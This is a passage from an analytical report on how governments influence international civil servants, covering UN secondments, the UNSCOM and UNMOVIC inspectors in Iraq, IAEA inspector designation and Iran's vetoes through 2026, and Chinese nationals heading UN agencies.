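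Staff who live abroad can lose the right to stay there when they lose their jobs. After the reporters left, the UN reminded them that under American rules their permission to stay in the United States ended with their employment. They had asked for unpaid leave until the Tribunal ruled so that they could remain lawfully, but the Tribunal's president had refused. An official who angers his government may therefore have to return to his country within weeks.

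It therefore matters how many of a state's nationals serve on such terms. Schwebel cited UN figures from 1986, when every Soviet national on the staff had a fixed-term contract, compared with 18.5 per cent of the French, 16.4 per cent of the Americans and 14 per cent of the British. He asked whether a state that insists on seconding all its nationals can be keeping its promise not to influence them. He welcomed the Group of 18's proposal that no more than half of any state's nationals should have fixed-term contracts. A cap would not have saved Yakimetz, but it would have made some other Soviet nationals' jobs more secure.

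### Whether governments would still lend experts

Governments have a serious argument for being able to recall their nationals. An army planner or a nuclear engineer takes years to train, and a ministry may agree to lend one only because it expects to get him back. If he can resign from national service and stay at the UN, the ministry may next time send someone it can spare, or nobody. In the UN's early years, Moscow had held back from sending its nationals for fear of defections.

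This argument was weak in the reporters' case, because the UN had paid for their training and they had no government jobs waiting for them. It is stronger for real secondments, as the Tribunal recognized when it accepted rotation as useful to both sides. Rotation gave the UN a supply of linguists, and China got them back with better skills.

It is hard to say how many governments would stop lending staff. In September 1991 Pérez de Cuéllar reported a substantial increase in career staff from countries that had once sent almost everyone on fixed terms. He attributed this to the general application of the 1982 resolution. But the Soviet Union had also changed its policy in 1988, so the increase is little evidence of how a government behaves when it opposes the shift to career appointments.

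A government that seconds an expert to the UN has its real interest in getting him back at the end of the agreed term, and it doesn't need control over renewals for that. The UN could make secondments non-renewable, with a guaranteed return. A government could then no longer reward a compliant official with two more years in New York, although it would still control his promotion at home. Non-renewable terms would not help someone who, like the reporters, is afraid to go back at all.

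### The rules since 1990

Judgement No. 482 caused problems well beyond the Chinese language services. Knox notes that the UN usually recorded a secondment with a line in the letter of appointment, so many others among the roughly 500 officials then on secondment may have had equally little documentation. In December 1990 the General Assembly affirmed that secondment was compatible with the Charter and asked for new rules.

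Pérez de Cuéllar thought the written agreements that the judges required were cumbersome, because national laws on secondment vary widely. In the United Nations' *Secondment from government service* (1991), he proposed that a letter of appointment signed by the official should be "conclusive proof" of a valid secondment. He promised to get enough documents from the government first. But the reporters had accepted letters saying they were on secondment, so under this rule they could not have argued that their secondments were not genuine.

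The Assembly adopted part of his text. The staff regulation on letters of appointment, printed in the United Nations' *Appointment and promotion*, now mentions staff "on secondment from government service". But the "conclusive proof" clause became weaker, and a signed letter now counts as evidence of secondment, together with documents showing the terms that the government and the official agreed on.

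The UN's recruitment manual has an entry titled "Secondment from government service", the same title as the UN's 1991 report. The entry requires a government employee to join the Secretariat on secondment unless she can show that she has resigned and that her employer accepted the resignation. The UN asks her country's mission to agree before hiring her and before any extension. An agreement among the UN, the government and the official sets out the terms, and she keeps her right to return to her old job.

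These rules satisfy the Higgins definition much better than the UN's practice in 1984 did. They also put a government that refuses an extension in a stronger position than China was in 1989, because secondments are now likely to be genuine. The condition that the employer must accept a resignation also strengthens the government's position. Yakimetz and Zhou both told their governments they were resigning, but there is no sign that either government accepted. The condition applies to recruitment, so it may not bind an official who resigns while at the UN.

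Some member states' laws on active-duty soldiers and police officers conflict with the UN's staff rules. The UN General Assembly (2024) extended exceptional arrangements for these personnel until 1 July 2027 and invited the Secretary-General to consider more ways to protect their impartiality.

The rules on surrendered salaries are much less developed. The reporters asked the Tribunal to declare that the UN should reimburse them from the Tax Equalization Fund, which it uses to even out the effect of national taxes on staff pay. The judges did not rule on this because the reporters had raised it too late and the Secretary-General had not yet decided on it. He had told them that he was examining deductions from staff salaries and had taken the matter up with the International Civil Service Commission. The Commission's report for 1990 has a section on the subject.

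Under the recruitment manual, the UN pays seconded officials itself, but the entry has no rule against a government collecting part of the money afterwards. An official who wanted to refuse to pay would have to rely mainly on Article 100. If she complained that her government was breaking its own duties under that article, she would face the same obstacle as Yakimetz did in 1987, because the UN's staff courts judge the organization, not its member states.

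## Weapons inspectors in Iraq and Iran

To find a hidden weapons programme, an international organization needs people who know how such programmes work, and most of these people work for governments. The UN faced this problem in 1991, after the Gulf War, when the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to see that Iraq did so. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, handled the nuclear side.

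UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from governments, which chose them and kept paying them. A home government could therefore influence its experts through selection, dependence and instruction at the same time. Even Soviet officials at the UN had drawn UN salaries, although they handed them over to their government. Borrowing experts let UNSCOM get specialists quickly, and its first team was in Iraq within ten weeks of the Security Council's resolution.

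Some of the borrowed experts were intelligence officers. David Kay, an American who led early nuclear inspections, told USA Today that he had personally taken the first British and French intelligence officers into Iraq and that "they all brought different skills". The World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan source, reprinted the remark as proof that governments had supplied spies, but an intelligence officer can read captured documents for an inspection team without spying for anyone else. Still, Iraq had reason to wonder whether some inspectors were spying. It expelled the American inspectors for a time in the autumn of 1997, and in January 1998 it blocked a team led by Scott Ritter, a former US Marine, complaining that the team had too many Americans and Britons.

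### How the United States used its access

Iraqi security units were moving documents and equipment to keep them from inspectors, and UNSCOM tried to catch them by listening to their radios. Ritter went to Israel and persuaded its intelligence agency, the Mossad, to provide scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks, according to Time magazine. British intelligence helped decipher the recordings. By the end of 1997, Richard Butler, the Australian who had just taken over UNSCOM from the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, worried that an Iraqi search would expose the team. The recordings were also piling up faster than anyone could process them.

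Ritter says that in March 1998 the United States pressed Britain and Israel to stop helping and took over the eavesdropping, with Butler's approval. His account comes from a 1999 press report reprinted by the Global Policy Forum, an advocacy group. The American government later confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded transmissions. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, citing the Washington Post, reported that the government gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

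UN inspectors who listened for signs of Iraq's hidden weapons also picked up information about Saddam Hussein's security. American officials blamed Iraq for this, since the institutions that hid the weapons also guarded the regime. They had a point, because orders to move a crate of documents and orders to move Saddam went out through the same services, and nobody could listen for one without hearing the other. But the UN team could decide what to do with the information about Saddam. The inspector Scott Ritter said that when his team picked up anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". The United States wanted Saddam removed from power, so it had a strong reason to keep that information.

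The United States also ran an operation inside UNSCOM that the commission's leaders say they knew nothing about. Barton Gellman of the Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American intelligence services had for three years put agents and eavesdropping equipment into the inspection teams to listen to the Iraqi military. An American official told him why Washington had kept this from both Ekeus and Butler: "We did not want to rely on a multinational body" that might not go on operating as it had. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the operation gathered information unrelated to banned weapons.

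The evidence for these operations is uneven. The United States confirmed that it had intercepted the security services' radio traffic but refused to comment directly on the covert operation. Accounts of that operation come from unnamed officials, though one of them was defending it. Ritter's further claim that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM since 1992 rests mainly on his word, and he had resigned in anger at American policy and was about to publish a book.

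### Who told the press, and what it cost

On 6 January 1999, the Washington Post reported that Secretary-General Kofi Annan had what he considered convincing evidence that UNSCOM inspectors had helped American eavesdropping. The Post's sources were Annan's confidants. American officials accused his aides of leaking, according to IPS's *No Signs of Thaw on Iraq* (1999). William Arkin, an American military analyst quoted by the blog Emptywheel, says Annan's office hired him to look into the allegations in 1998, some months before they became public. He says UNSCOM was indeed being used to help overthrow the Iraqi government.

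Butler told the Boston Globe, "Are we spies? Absolutely not." Ekeus said that UN inspectors, not Americans, had run and controlled the eavesdropping. Ritter agreed with Ekeus about the years before March 1998. If Ritter is also right about what followed, Butler knew that the United States was collecting the material and passing on only part of it, so his denial was at best true of his own staff.

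The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq was refusing to have them back when the reports of U.S. spying appeared. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, reported that some officials and diplomats in New York thought the news had reduced any chance that the inspection system, or Butler's tenure, would survive. Some also feared for other UN disarmament work. Butler left that summer, and by April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had also left.

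Iraq's refusal and the split in the Security Council might have ended UNSCOM even without the disclosures. But the disclosures made UNSCOM much harder to defend, because Iraq had complained of spies for years and was partly right. Arkin makes the more serious charge that the eavesdropping mapped Saddam's inner circle and guards well enough to choose bombing targets in December 1998. This is one analyst's account, although he had worked on the question for the UN. Any state that admits inspectors while it fears an attack will worry that inspections could help the attacker choose targets.

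### Blix's rules for the new commission

On 17 December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. In resolution 1284 the UN Security Council asked for staff "who would be regarded as international civil servants subject to Article 100". Hans Blix, a Swede who had run the IAEA for sixteen years, became the commission's head and wrote the staffing plan, which the United Nations (2000) issued that April and the Council approved. It changed several things:

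- **Contracts.** The UN employed and paid most of the staff, using money from Iraqi oil sales. UNSCOM's remaining loaned experts could apply for the new posts but had to compete for them. Blix would accept experts free of charge from governments only in special circumstances and with his own express approval.
- **Recruitment.** Staff and inspection teams were to come from the broadest possible range of countries. Blix also kept a roster of part-time specialists, who got UN contracts when he called them up.
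- **Training.** Everyone on the roster first had to take UNMOVIC's own courses. These covered weapons technology, civilian industry and safety, and also national sensitivities and how to handle hostile situations.
- **Intelligence.** Only Blix and one office could receive intelligence from governments. The official in charge assessed it and shared sensitive items only with people Blix named. The flow was to be "one-way only".

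UNMOVIC also took charge of installing and maintaining its own equipment. This probably mattered as much as the contracts, because the covert American operation had depended on bringing in equipment with the inspection teams.

The one-way rule had a gap, because the plan let the office ask governments for clarification and tell them what would be of particular interest. An intelligence service can learn a good deal from such questions. If inspectors ask for more about one building, the service knows that they have noticed it and do not yet understand it. UNMOVIC could hardly have avoided asking, since it depended on governments for tips about hidden sites.

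Governments also kept some say over who went. In November 2000 UNMOVIC again asked member states for suitable candidates for its third training course. Under UNMOVIC, unlike UNSCOM, Blix could turn down a candidate, and governments stopped paying candidates once they were hired. A UN contract does not stop someone from secretly working for an intelligence service, as the United States had seen with Soviet UN officials in New York. To limit the damage such a person could do, UNMOVIC shared the sites, timing and evidence for inspections only with those who needed them.

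The Security Council also gave Blix a College of Commissioners, whom he had to consult on important decisions and on his reports to the Council, but who could not stop an inspection. The Arms Control Association thought at the time that the commissioners might serve as envoys from the Council's members and settle disputes before they reached it. The League's German and Italian reformers had wanted a similar body for the Secretary-General in 1930.

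### Who trusted UNMOVIC

Eleven members of the Security Council voted for resolution 1284, while China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained, according to Inside Defense's *UN Security Council establishes new monitoring system*. Iraq rejected the resolution and kept inspectors out for almost three more years. It let them return in November 2002 because the United States was threatening war. That month, in resolution 1441, the Council confirmed that UNMOVIC alone would decide who was on its teams.

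By late January 2003 Blix had 260 staff from 60 countries in Iraq, about 100 of them inspectors. Despite the new contracts, Saddam Hussein had already accused them of doing intelligence work. He may have believed this old charge, or he may have found it useful.

France and Russia had abstained in 1999, but early in 2003 they argued that the inspectors should have more time. They also opposed the war, so their position is weak evidence of what they thought of UNMOVIC's staff. Blix's conduct is better evidence that the commission was independent. In February the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented satellite pictures of trucks as a sign that Iraq was clearing a chemical weapons site before an inspection. Nine days later Blix, who depended on American intelligence for leads, publicly told the Council that the movements could just as easily have been routine.

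Unlike Saddam, Washington complained that the inspectors would not find the weapons it believed Iraq was hiding. American and British forces invaded in March 2003. Duelfer, who had been Butler's deputy at UNSCOM, then led the American search for the weapons and reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles. His finding supported UNMOVIC, which had not claimed to find any.

The reform therefore produced a commission that could work carefully and resist its main source of intelligence. But it did not win the trust of Iraq or the United States, the two governments that decided whether inspections would continue.

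### The IAEA and the right to refuse an inspector

The IAEA's inspectors are its own employees, and they owe it the same kind of loyalty that UN officials owe the UN. The agency has always hired nationals of rival powers, including Soviets during the Cold War. But it cannot send an inspector to a state unless that state has agreed to the individual, a procedure called designation.

The rules are in a model agreement that the IAEA's member states worked out in the early 1970s for countries that had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Iran's agreement, in force since 1974, follows it closely. Designation works like this:

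1. The IAEA's Director General sends the state the inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications.
2. The state has thirty days to accept or refuse.
3. If it accepts, the Director General may designate the inspector for that state.
4. The state can object at any later time, and need not give a reason. The IAEA then has to propose someone else.
5. If a state refuses inspectors repeatedly and this impedes inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit, "with a view to appropriate action".

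Iraq had no right to refuse particular inspectors, because it was a defeated state under orders from the Security Council. The NPT countries had accepted inspections voluntarily. West Germany, for example, was building a nuclear industry and feared that inspectors from the nuclear powers would pass its industrial secrets to its competitors. The right to refuse a particular person made it easier for such states to accept inspectors at all.

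The fifth step is the only limit on the state, and the agreement does not say how many refusals are too many or what action the Board may take. A state that refuses a few inspectors at a time can say that it has not impeded inspections, as long as it leaves the IAEA enough others to carry out its visits.

### Iran's refusals in 2007 and 2023

In January 2007, a month after the Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran refused 38 inspectors at once. The IAEA replied that it still had enough designated inspectors to do its work in Iran, and the inspections continued.

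In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several more inspectors, soon after removing another. The IAEA (2023) said they were among its most experienced experts on enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in reactors or, taken further, in bombs. They made up about a third of its core group for Iran. According to Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023), a diplomat in Vienna said that Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors, and that the team already had no Americans or Britons.

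Iran's foreign ministry said it was retaliating for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). It did not accuse the inspectors themselves of anything. Iran thus punished members of an international staff for what their home governments had done, the same mistake the United States made in 1985 when it limited the travel of UN staff by nationality. Each inspector had promised to act only for the IAEA, and Iran gave that promise no weight without showing that anyone had broken it.

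Rafael Grossi, the Argentine head of the IAEA, called the loss a "very serious blow", though his agency conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted Iran's action. He told the Board that Iran's conduct was unprecedented, but the Board took no action when it met that November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

The loss was serious because much of an inspector's skill is knowledge of a particular plant. A newcomer can count cylinders and check seals, but someone who knows how a plant should look is much more likely to notice irregularities. In January 2023, IAEA inspectors at Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran had built inside a mountain, noticed that the pipes joining two groups of centrifuges were not connected as Iran had declared.

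The veto may also affect inspectors who stay. Inspectors who want to keep working on Iran know that Iran can remove them from that work by letter, and that it is more likely to remove persistent ones. This gives the inspected state influence over international staff similar to that of a home government. There is no evidence that any IAEA inspector has held back for this reason, but it would be hard to detect.

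### The pages from Fordow

An IAEA inspector sees things a state would not show a foreign diplomat, so the model agreement also has confidentiality rules. The IAEA must protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may not publish what it learns or pass it to any state, organization or person, with two main exceptions. It can give specific information to the Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as the job requires. It can also publish summaries of a state's nuclear material if the Board decides to and the state agrees. A state can ask the IAEA to study particularly sensitive design information on the state's own premises rather than take it away.

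Two inspectors breached these arrangements in 2025. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that, after an inspection at Fordow on 14 May, they took to Vienna some pages of the document describing the plant's design. They should have left the pages in the IAEA's working space at the plant. The IAEA called this an oversight, expressed regret and returned the pages on 26 May, less than four weeks before American aircraft bombed Fordow.

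On 14 August Iran wrote that the two inspectors had breached the safeguards agreement and objected to their continued designation. The IAEA considered this unjustified. It said the pages contained some description of the interior but nothing that compromised the plant's security, and that nobody had breached confidentiality.

The IAEA was judging its own staff, but it probably had the stronger argument about harm. Iran has offered no evidence that the pages reached the United States, which had been studying Fordow for more than fifteen years. Iran was right about the two inspectors' conduct, since they did remove papers that should have stayed. Designation handled the dispute fairly well, because Iran could exclude the two without proving that they were spies, and the IAEA could keep employing them without admitting that they were. Under the American loyalty scheme, by contrast, an official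 whom one government distrusted might lose her job.

### Iran's case against the IAEA since the bombing

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Some Iranian accusations since then have been wild, such as the claim in July 2025 by Mahmoud Nabavian, a member of parliament, that inspectors had carried spy chips in their shoes. Iran has pressed a more serious charge in Vienna. *Iran Rejects IAEA Calls to Resume Nuclear Inspections*, from Al-Ahed News, an outlet friendly to Tehran, reports that in September 2026 Iran's mission accused the IAEA of exposing "highly confidential information" about the nature and whereabouts of the country's nuclear stockpiles while its enemies were looking for targets. In November Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, asked whether information from inspections could help the United States strike again, citing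 American rewards for information about Iran's nuclear sites and scientists.

Information from inspections can reach the United States without a disloyal inspector, because the IAEA may give specific information to its Board, on which the United States sits. In November 2025 the Board asked Director General Rafael Grossi to report regularly on Iran's enriched uranium, including its locations. His June 2026 report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, mentions regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level used in bombs. The Board made the report public six days later.

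The IAEA has a good answer to part of this. It saw the traffic at Isfahan on satellite pictures that anyone could buy, and American satellites are better. Safeguards are also meant to tell governments where the uranium is. But this answer does not help a state that expects one of those governments to bomb it. UNMOVIC's one-way rule would not help either, because UNMOVIC too had to report to a Security Council that included the United States. Staffing rules can stop an inspector from secretly passing information to her government, but they cannot keep it from a government that is entitled to read the report.

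### Where inspections stood at the end of 2026

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran for safety reasons at the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported in February 2026 that inspectors had visited each undamaged facility at least once. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the Board adopted a resolution against Iran.

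The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since then the IAEA has inspected only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, in June and September. In September its Board also referred Iran to the Security Council for breaching its safeguards obligations, for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Before the first attacks, the IAEA had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. In November 2026 it could not say where the material was or whether any had been diverted to weapons.

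Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, says inspectors cannot visit the bombed sites until a protocol for wartime inspections is approved (*Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, Press TV, Iranian state television, 2026). Najafi told the Board in November that Iran would judge each inspection request case by case and reconsider which designated inspectors it admits, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*. He claimed a legal right to suspend the safeguards agreement altogether but said Iran had not used it. Grossi says a state cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances.

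Under the agreement's designation process, a state decides once whether to accept an inspector, who can then return for routine visits. Najafi's case-by-case rule would go well beyond this by letting Iran reconsider the inspector for each visit.

Governments' trust in the IAEA now follows their position on the war. In a joint statement in September 2026, France, Germany, Britain and the United States praised its "professional, independent, and impartial work" (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). At the same Board of Governors meeting, Najafi's *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026) called its reporting "unprofessional, unobjective, semi-technical, and politically influenced". If the diplomat in Vienna was right, Iran had no American, British, French or German inspectors after 2023, but removing them did not increase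 its trust in the findings.

### The price of a veto

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, loses experienced inspectors because of its own rules. Its member states decided that it should not be a career organization, so it gives no permanent contracts and normally limits total service to seven years. The limit keeps any group of officials, or any nationality, from settling into the senior posts, and it brings in people with recent experience of the chemical industry.

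The OPCW's limit on length of service means that it trains inspectors and then has to let them go. In 2011 its members allowed the Director-General to keep some staff longer to check the destruction of chemical weapons. An inspector in her sixth year has to think about her next employer. If she specializes in chemical weapons, that may well be her own government, which brings back the dependence that a UN-style contract was supposed to end.

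The OPCW's designation rules are better than its tenure rule. A state can refuse inspectors, as it can under the IAEA's agreement, but an objection to someone it has already accepted takes effect only after thirty days. Once the OPCW has notified a state of an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone from that team. If refusals leave too few inspectors or otherwise hamper the work, the Director-General must take the matter to the Executive Council.

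| Body | Who employs the inspectors | Can the inspected state refuse one? | Which governments receive the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM | Mostly their own governments | No | Security Council members |
| UNMOVIC | The UN | No | Security Council members |
| IAEA | The IAEA | Yes, at any time | The 35 states on its Board |
| OPCW | The OPCW, normally for seven years at most | Yes, but not once it has notice of the inspection | Members of its Executive Council |

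Iraq had no veto over inspectors, but UNSCOM and UNMOVIC still lacked secure access. Iraq blocked teams it disliked, and the Security Council could make it stop only by threatening force. Most states that accept inspections face no such threat. A right to refuse inspectors is an easy way to reassure these states, and some would probably not have signed inspection agreements without it. The IAEA worked in Iran for decades on these terms, and even after 2023 its remaining inspectors were still measuring Iran's uranium.

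The rule treats a state that objects to one inspector because of something he did the same way as a state that removes every expert of two nationalities to punish their governments. Iran did the first in August 2025 and the second in September 2023, and the IAEA had the same weak remedy both times. A state can also remove the inspectors it least wants, who are likely to be the ones who know most. The agency still has a full team afterward, which makes it hard to persuade a Board of 35 governments that anything has gone wrong. A rule that protected experience as well as numbers, for instance by guaranteeing the agency a minimum share of inspectors who have worked at a state's plants before, would have given Grossi a breach to report in 2023.

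## Chinese nationals at the head of international organizations

Between August 2019 and July 2021, Chinese nationals led four of the UN's fifteen specialized agencies, which are separate organizations with their own members and budgets. No other country's nationals led more than one. Many Western officials feared that Beijing would use these four officials as Moscow had used its nationals in the UN Secretariat during the Cold War.

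| Agency | Chinese head | In office | Career before becoming head | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Houlin Zhao | 2015–2022 | Engineer for a Chinese ministry, then ITU manager | American |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Liu Fang | 2015–2021 | Chinese aviation authority for 20 years, then ICAO manager for 8 | Colombian |
| UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) | Li Yong | 2013–2021 | Vice-minister of finance | German |
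| Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | Qu Dongyu | Since 2019 | Vice-minister of agriculture | Election in 2027 |

The careers in the table come from a list of Chinese nationals in senior international posts, *PRC Representation in International Organizations* (2021), published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. In the commission's updated list, *People's Republic of China (PRC) Representation in International Organizations* (2026), Qu was the only Chinese national still heading a specialized agency. The commission found no Chinese nationals in the top leadership of the ITU, UNESCO, the World Health Organization (WHO) or the agencies for weather and post.

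Chinese nationals are more common as deputies than as heads. In April 2026 they held deputy posts at the International Monetary Fund, the World Trade Organization, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the IAEA, among others. The commission's list is long partly because it includes people who are supposed to represent China. For example, it includes China's finance minister, who sits on the World Bank's Board of Governors, where every member state has a representative. He is not required to be independent of his government, so his inclusion is no cause for concern.

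China may soon lose the top post at the FAO too. Qu's second and last term ends on 31 July 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Erdogan pide en la FAO el apoyo a la candidatura de Mehdi* (2026). By October 2026, candidates had come forward from Ireland, Spain, Italy, Turkey and Angola, and other states could still nominate someone. The Italian candidate, Maurizio Martina, is Qu's deputy. The African Union has endorsed the Angolan candidate, Josefa Sacko, according to allAfrica's *African Union Approves Josefa Sacko's Candidacy for FAO Leadership*.

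### Elected heads and appointed officials

Member states choose the heads of the specialized agencies, and at the FAO every member has one vote. The UN Secretary-General appoints the heads of the UN's own departments, and agency heads appoint most of the people under them. Elected and appointed officials have the same duty of independence, but an elected head usually needed a government's help to get the job.

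This is true of candidates from every country. Two officials from Ireland's agriculture ministry are supporting the campaign of Phil Hogan, the Irish candidate to lead the FAO, according to The Irish Times' *Phil Hogan's UN job race* (2026). A head who wants a second term also needs the votes of many other governments, so he has a reason not to serve his own too openly, though that reason disappears in his last term.

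China campaigned hard for Qu in 2019, when he won 108 of 191 votes in the first round. *China already leads 4 of the 15 U.N. specialized agencies* (Lam and Fung, 2020) reports that China forgave debt owed by Cameroon a month before Cameroon withdrew its candidate. It also reports a claim by American officials that China threatened the export trade of Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay if they did not back Qu. The timing of the debt relief suggests a deal but doesn't prove one, and the claim about export threats comes from officials whose government was campaigning against Qu. If both stories are true, they are evidence of how much Beijing wanted the post, but they are little help in judging how Qu has used it.

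The most important appointed post held by a Chinese national is head of the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA). Four Chinese nationals in a row have held it since 2007. The current head, Li Junhua, joined China's foreign ministry in 1985, ran its department for international organizations and was ambassador to Italy before moving to the UN in 2022.

DESA mostly publishes statistics and serves meetings on development, but it also handles the paperwork for non-governmental organizations that want to attend UN meetings and helps manage the UN Peace and Development Trust Fund, whose only contributor is China. Lam and Fung note that Chinese officials have four of the five seats on the committee that advises the Secretary-General on which projects to support. Japan set up a similar fund for human security, but that fund's advisers come from various countries. According to USCC's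 2026 list, a Chinese national also heads the DESA office whose tasks include managing the Chinese fund.

A project can pass from a Chinese donor to a mostly Chinese committee and then to a Chinese manager in a department headed by a former Chinese ambassador. There is no public evidence that the manager has favoured Beijing's projects, and a sole donor would have a good deal of influence whoever managed its money. But the UN could easily have given the job to someone of another nationality, which would have given outsiders less reason to wonder about favouritism.

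### Wu Hongbo and the Uyghur activist

Wu Hongbo headed the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs from 2012 to 2017. He discussed his time at the UN on a Chinese state television programme in December 2018 and said, in Lam and Fung's translation, that where Chinese sovereignty and security were at stake, a Chinese international civil servant "will undoubtedly defend our country's interests".

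As an example, Wu told the audience that he had ordered the removal of Dolkun Isa, a leader of Uyghur exiles whom Beijing calls a terrorist, from a UN building in New York in April 2017. Isa was attending a UN forum on indigenous peoples there as the accredited representative of a non-governmental organization. UN security guards made him leave and did not tell him why.

Wu's account is the best evidence that a senior Chinese official used a UN post for his government, because he was describing his own conduct and others had already reported the expulsion. He did have a motive to exaggerate, since he was speaking to a patriotic audience at home and the story was more impressive if he had acted alone against Western pressure. But if the story is roughly true, he broke his oath, whether or not Beijing gave an order.

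Wu had left the UN by the time he spoke, and the UN can discipline only current staff. Beijing did not treat the remarks as an embarrassment and made him its special representative for European affairs in 2019.

Wu's words are weaker evidence about other Chinese officials. He said "we", but he was a career diplomat whose government had nominated him for the DESA post. A Chinese statistician who joined the UN through an examination might have been appalled by them.

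### Decisions that matched Beijing's position

Heads of agencies rarely explain themselves as Wu did. Outsiders usually see only a decision that suits Beijing, and have to ask whether someone from another country would have decided the same way.

Houlin Zhao of the ITU is the usual example. In April 2019, while the United States was urging its allies to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their mobile networks, Zhao told reporters in Geneva that nobody had yet proved the security claims against Huawei. He thought it unfair to blacklist the company without evidence and said it should be able to bid like any other. Washington thought he was speaking for Beijing. But his argument was defensible, and Britain decided the following January to let Huawei supply part of its network, although it reversed that decision within six months. The better criticism is that the head of a standards body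 had no need to comment on one company, especially the largest in his own country's industry.

Zhao also promoted the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and the ITU agreed in 2017 to cooperate with China on it. This proves very little about his loyalty, because agencies headed by people of other nationalities also supported the initiative. UNDP signed a similar agreement in 2016, when a New Zealander headed it. UNICEF, which has always had an American head, praised the initiative's capacity to "multiply our impact" on child poverty, and the UN's refugee chief, an Italian, welcomed it. Lam and Fung see such praise as a success for China's effort to present its own interests as the world's. If so, the effort worked on officials of other nationalities too, probably because their agencies wanted the money.

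Taiwan is a harder case. Beijing regards the island as part of China and opposes its separate participation in UN bodies. ICAO, the aviation agency, invited Taiwan's aviation officials to its assembly as guests in 2013 but not in 2016, when Liu Fang was Secretary General. Liu was not necessarily the reason, because Taiwan's voters had just elected Tsai Ing-wen, whose party Beijing distrusts, and Beijing withdrew the consent it had given under her predecessor.

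The WHO's invitations to Taiwan have followed Beijing's policy rather than the nationality of the WHO's head. Margaret Chan, whom China had nominated from Hong Kong, led the organization from 2007 to 2017. Taiwan attended its yearly assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, while Beijing agreed, but was not invited in 2017, when Beijing no longer agreed and Chan was still in office. Taiwan has remained excluded under her successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, an Ethiopian.

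In January 2020, as Covid-19 spread, ICAO went further and blocked the Twitter accounts of scholars, policy analysts and congressional staff who had asked whether it would include Taiwan in its planning. ICAO said the blocks kept irrelevant and offensive material out of its feeds. This is a poor defence, because many of the posts were polite questions. The UN's position on Taiwan limits whom ICAO may invite, but it does not require the agency to block people who ask about Taiwan. Still, nothing made public shows that Liu ordered the blocks, and press officers of any nationality can overreact to criticism.

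### The hacking of ICAO

In November 2016 hackers broke into ICAO's computers. CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, obtained internal documents and reported in February 2019 that the attack appeared to be the work of a group linked to the Chinese government. The hackers could use ICAO's website to infect visitors' computers, including those of officials from member states. According to the documents, some of ICAO's technical staff had tried to hide how badly they had handled the attack, and Liu had not acted on advice to investigate them. ICAO replied that the reports greatly exaggerated the attack, that it knew of no serious harm to its partners and that it had since improved its security.

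The documents fit two explanations. Liu may have been protecting Beijing, or she may have hoped, as embarrassed managers often do, that the matter would go away, which would have been a failure of management but not of loyalty. ICAO has not released enough information for outsiders to tell which is correct.

ICAO could have avoided the question by keeping Liu out of the decision. When investigators suspect a particular state, someone from another country should decide how far the inquiry goes. This rule would not imply anything about the official who steps aside, and it would have protected both Liu's reputation and ICAO's. But an agency head cannot easily hand such a decision to her own subordinates, so it would have had to go to an outside investigator or to the member states.

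### Names of activists in Geneva

The dispute over the UN's human rights office began with a request much like the one in this report's opening example. Before sessions of the Human Rights Council in Geneva, Chinese diplomats asked the office whether particular people, including Uyghur and Tibetan activists, were coming. Emma Reilly, an Irish lawyer on the staff, objected in 2013 when she learned that colleagues were answering. She said the activists did not know their attendance was being disclosed and that the Chinese authorities could punish their relatives at home.

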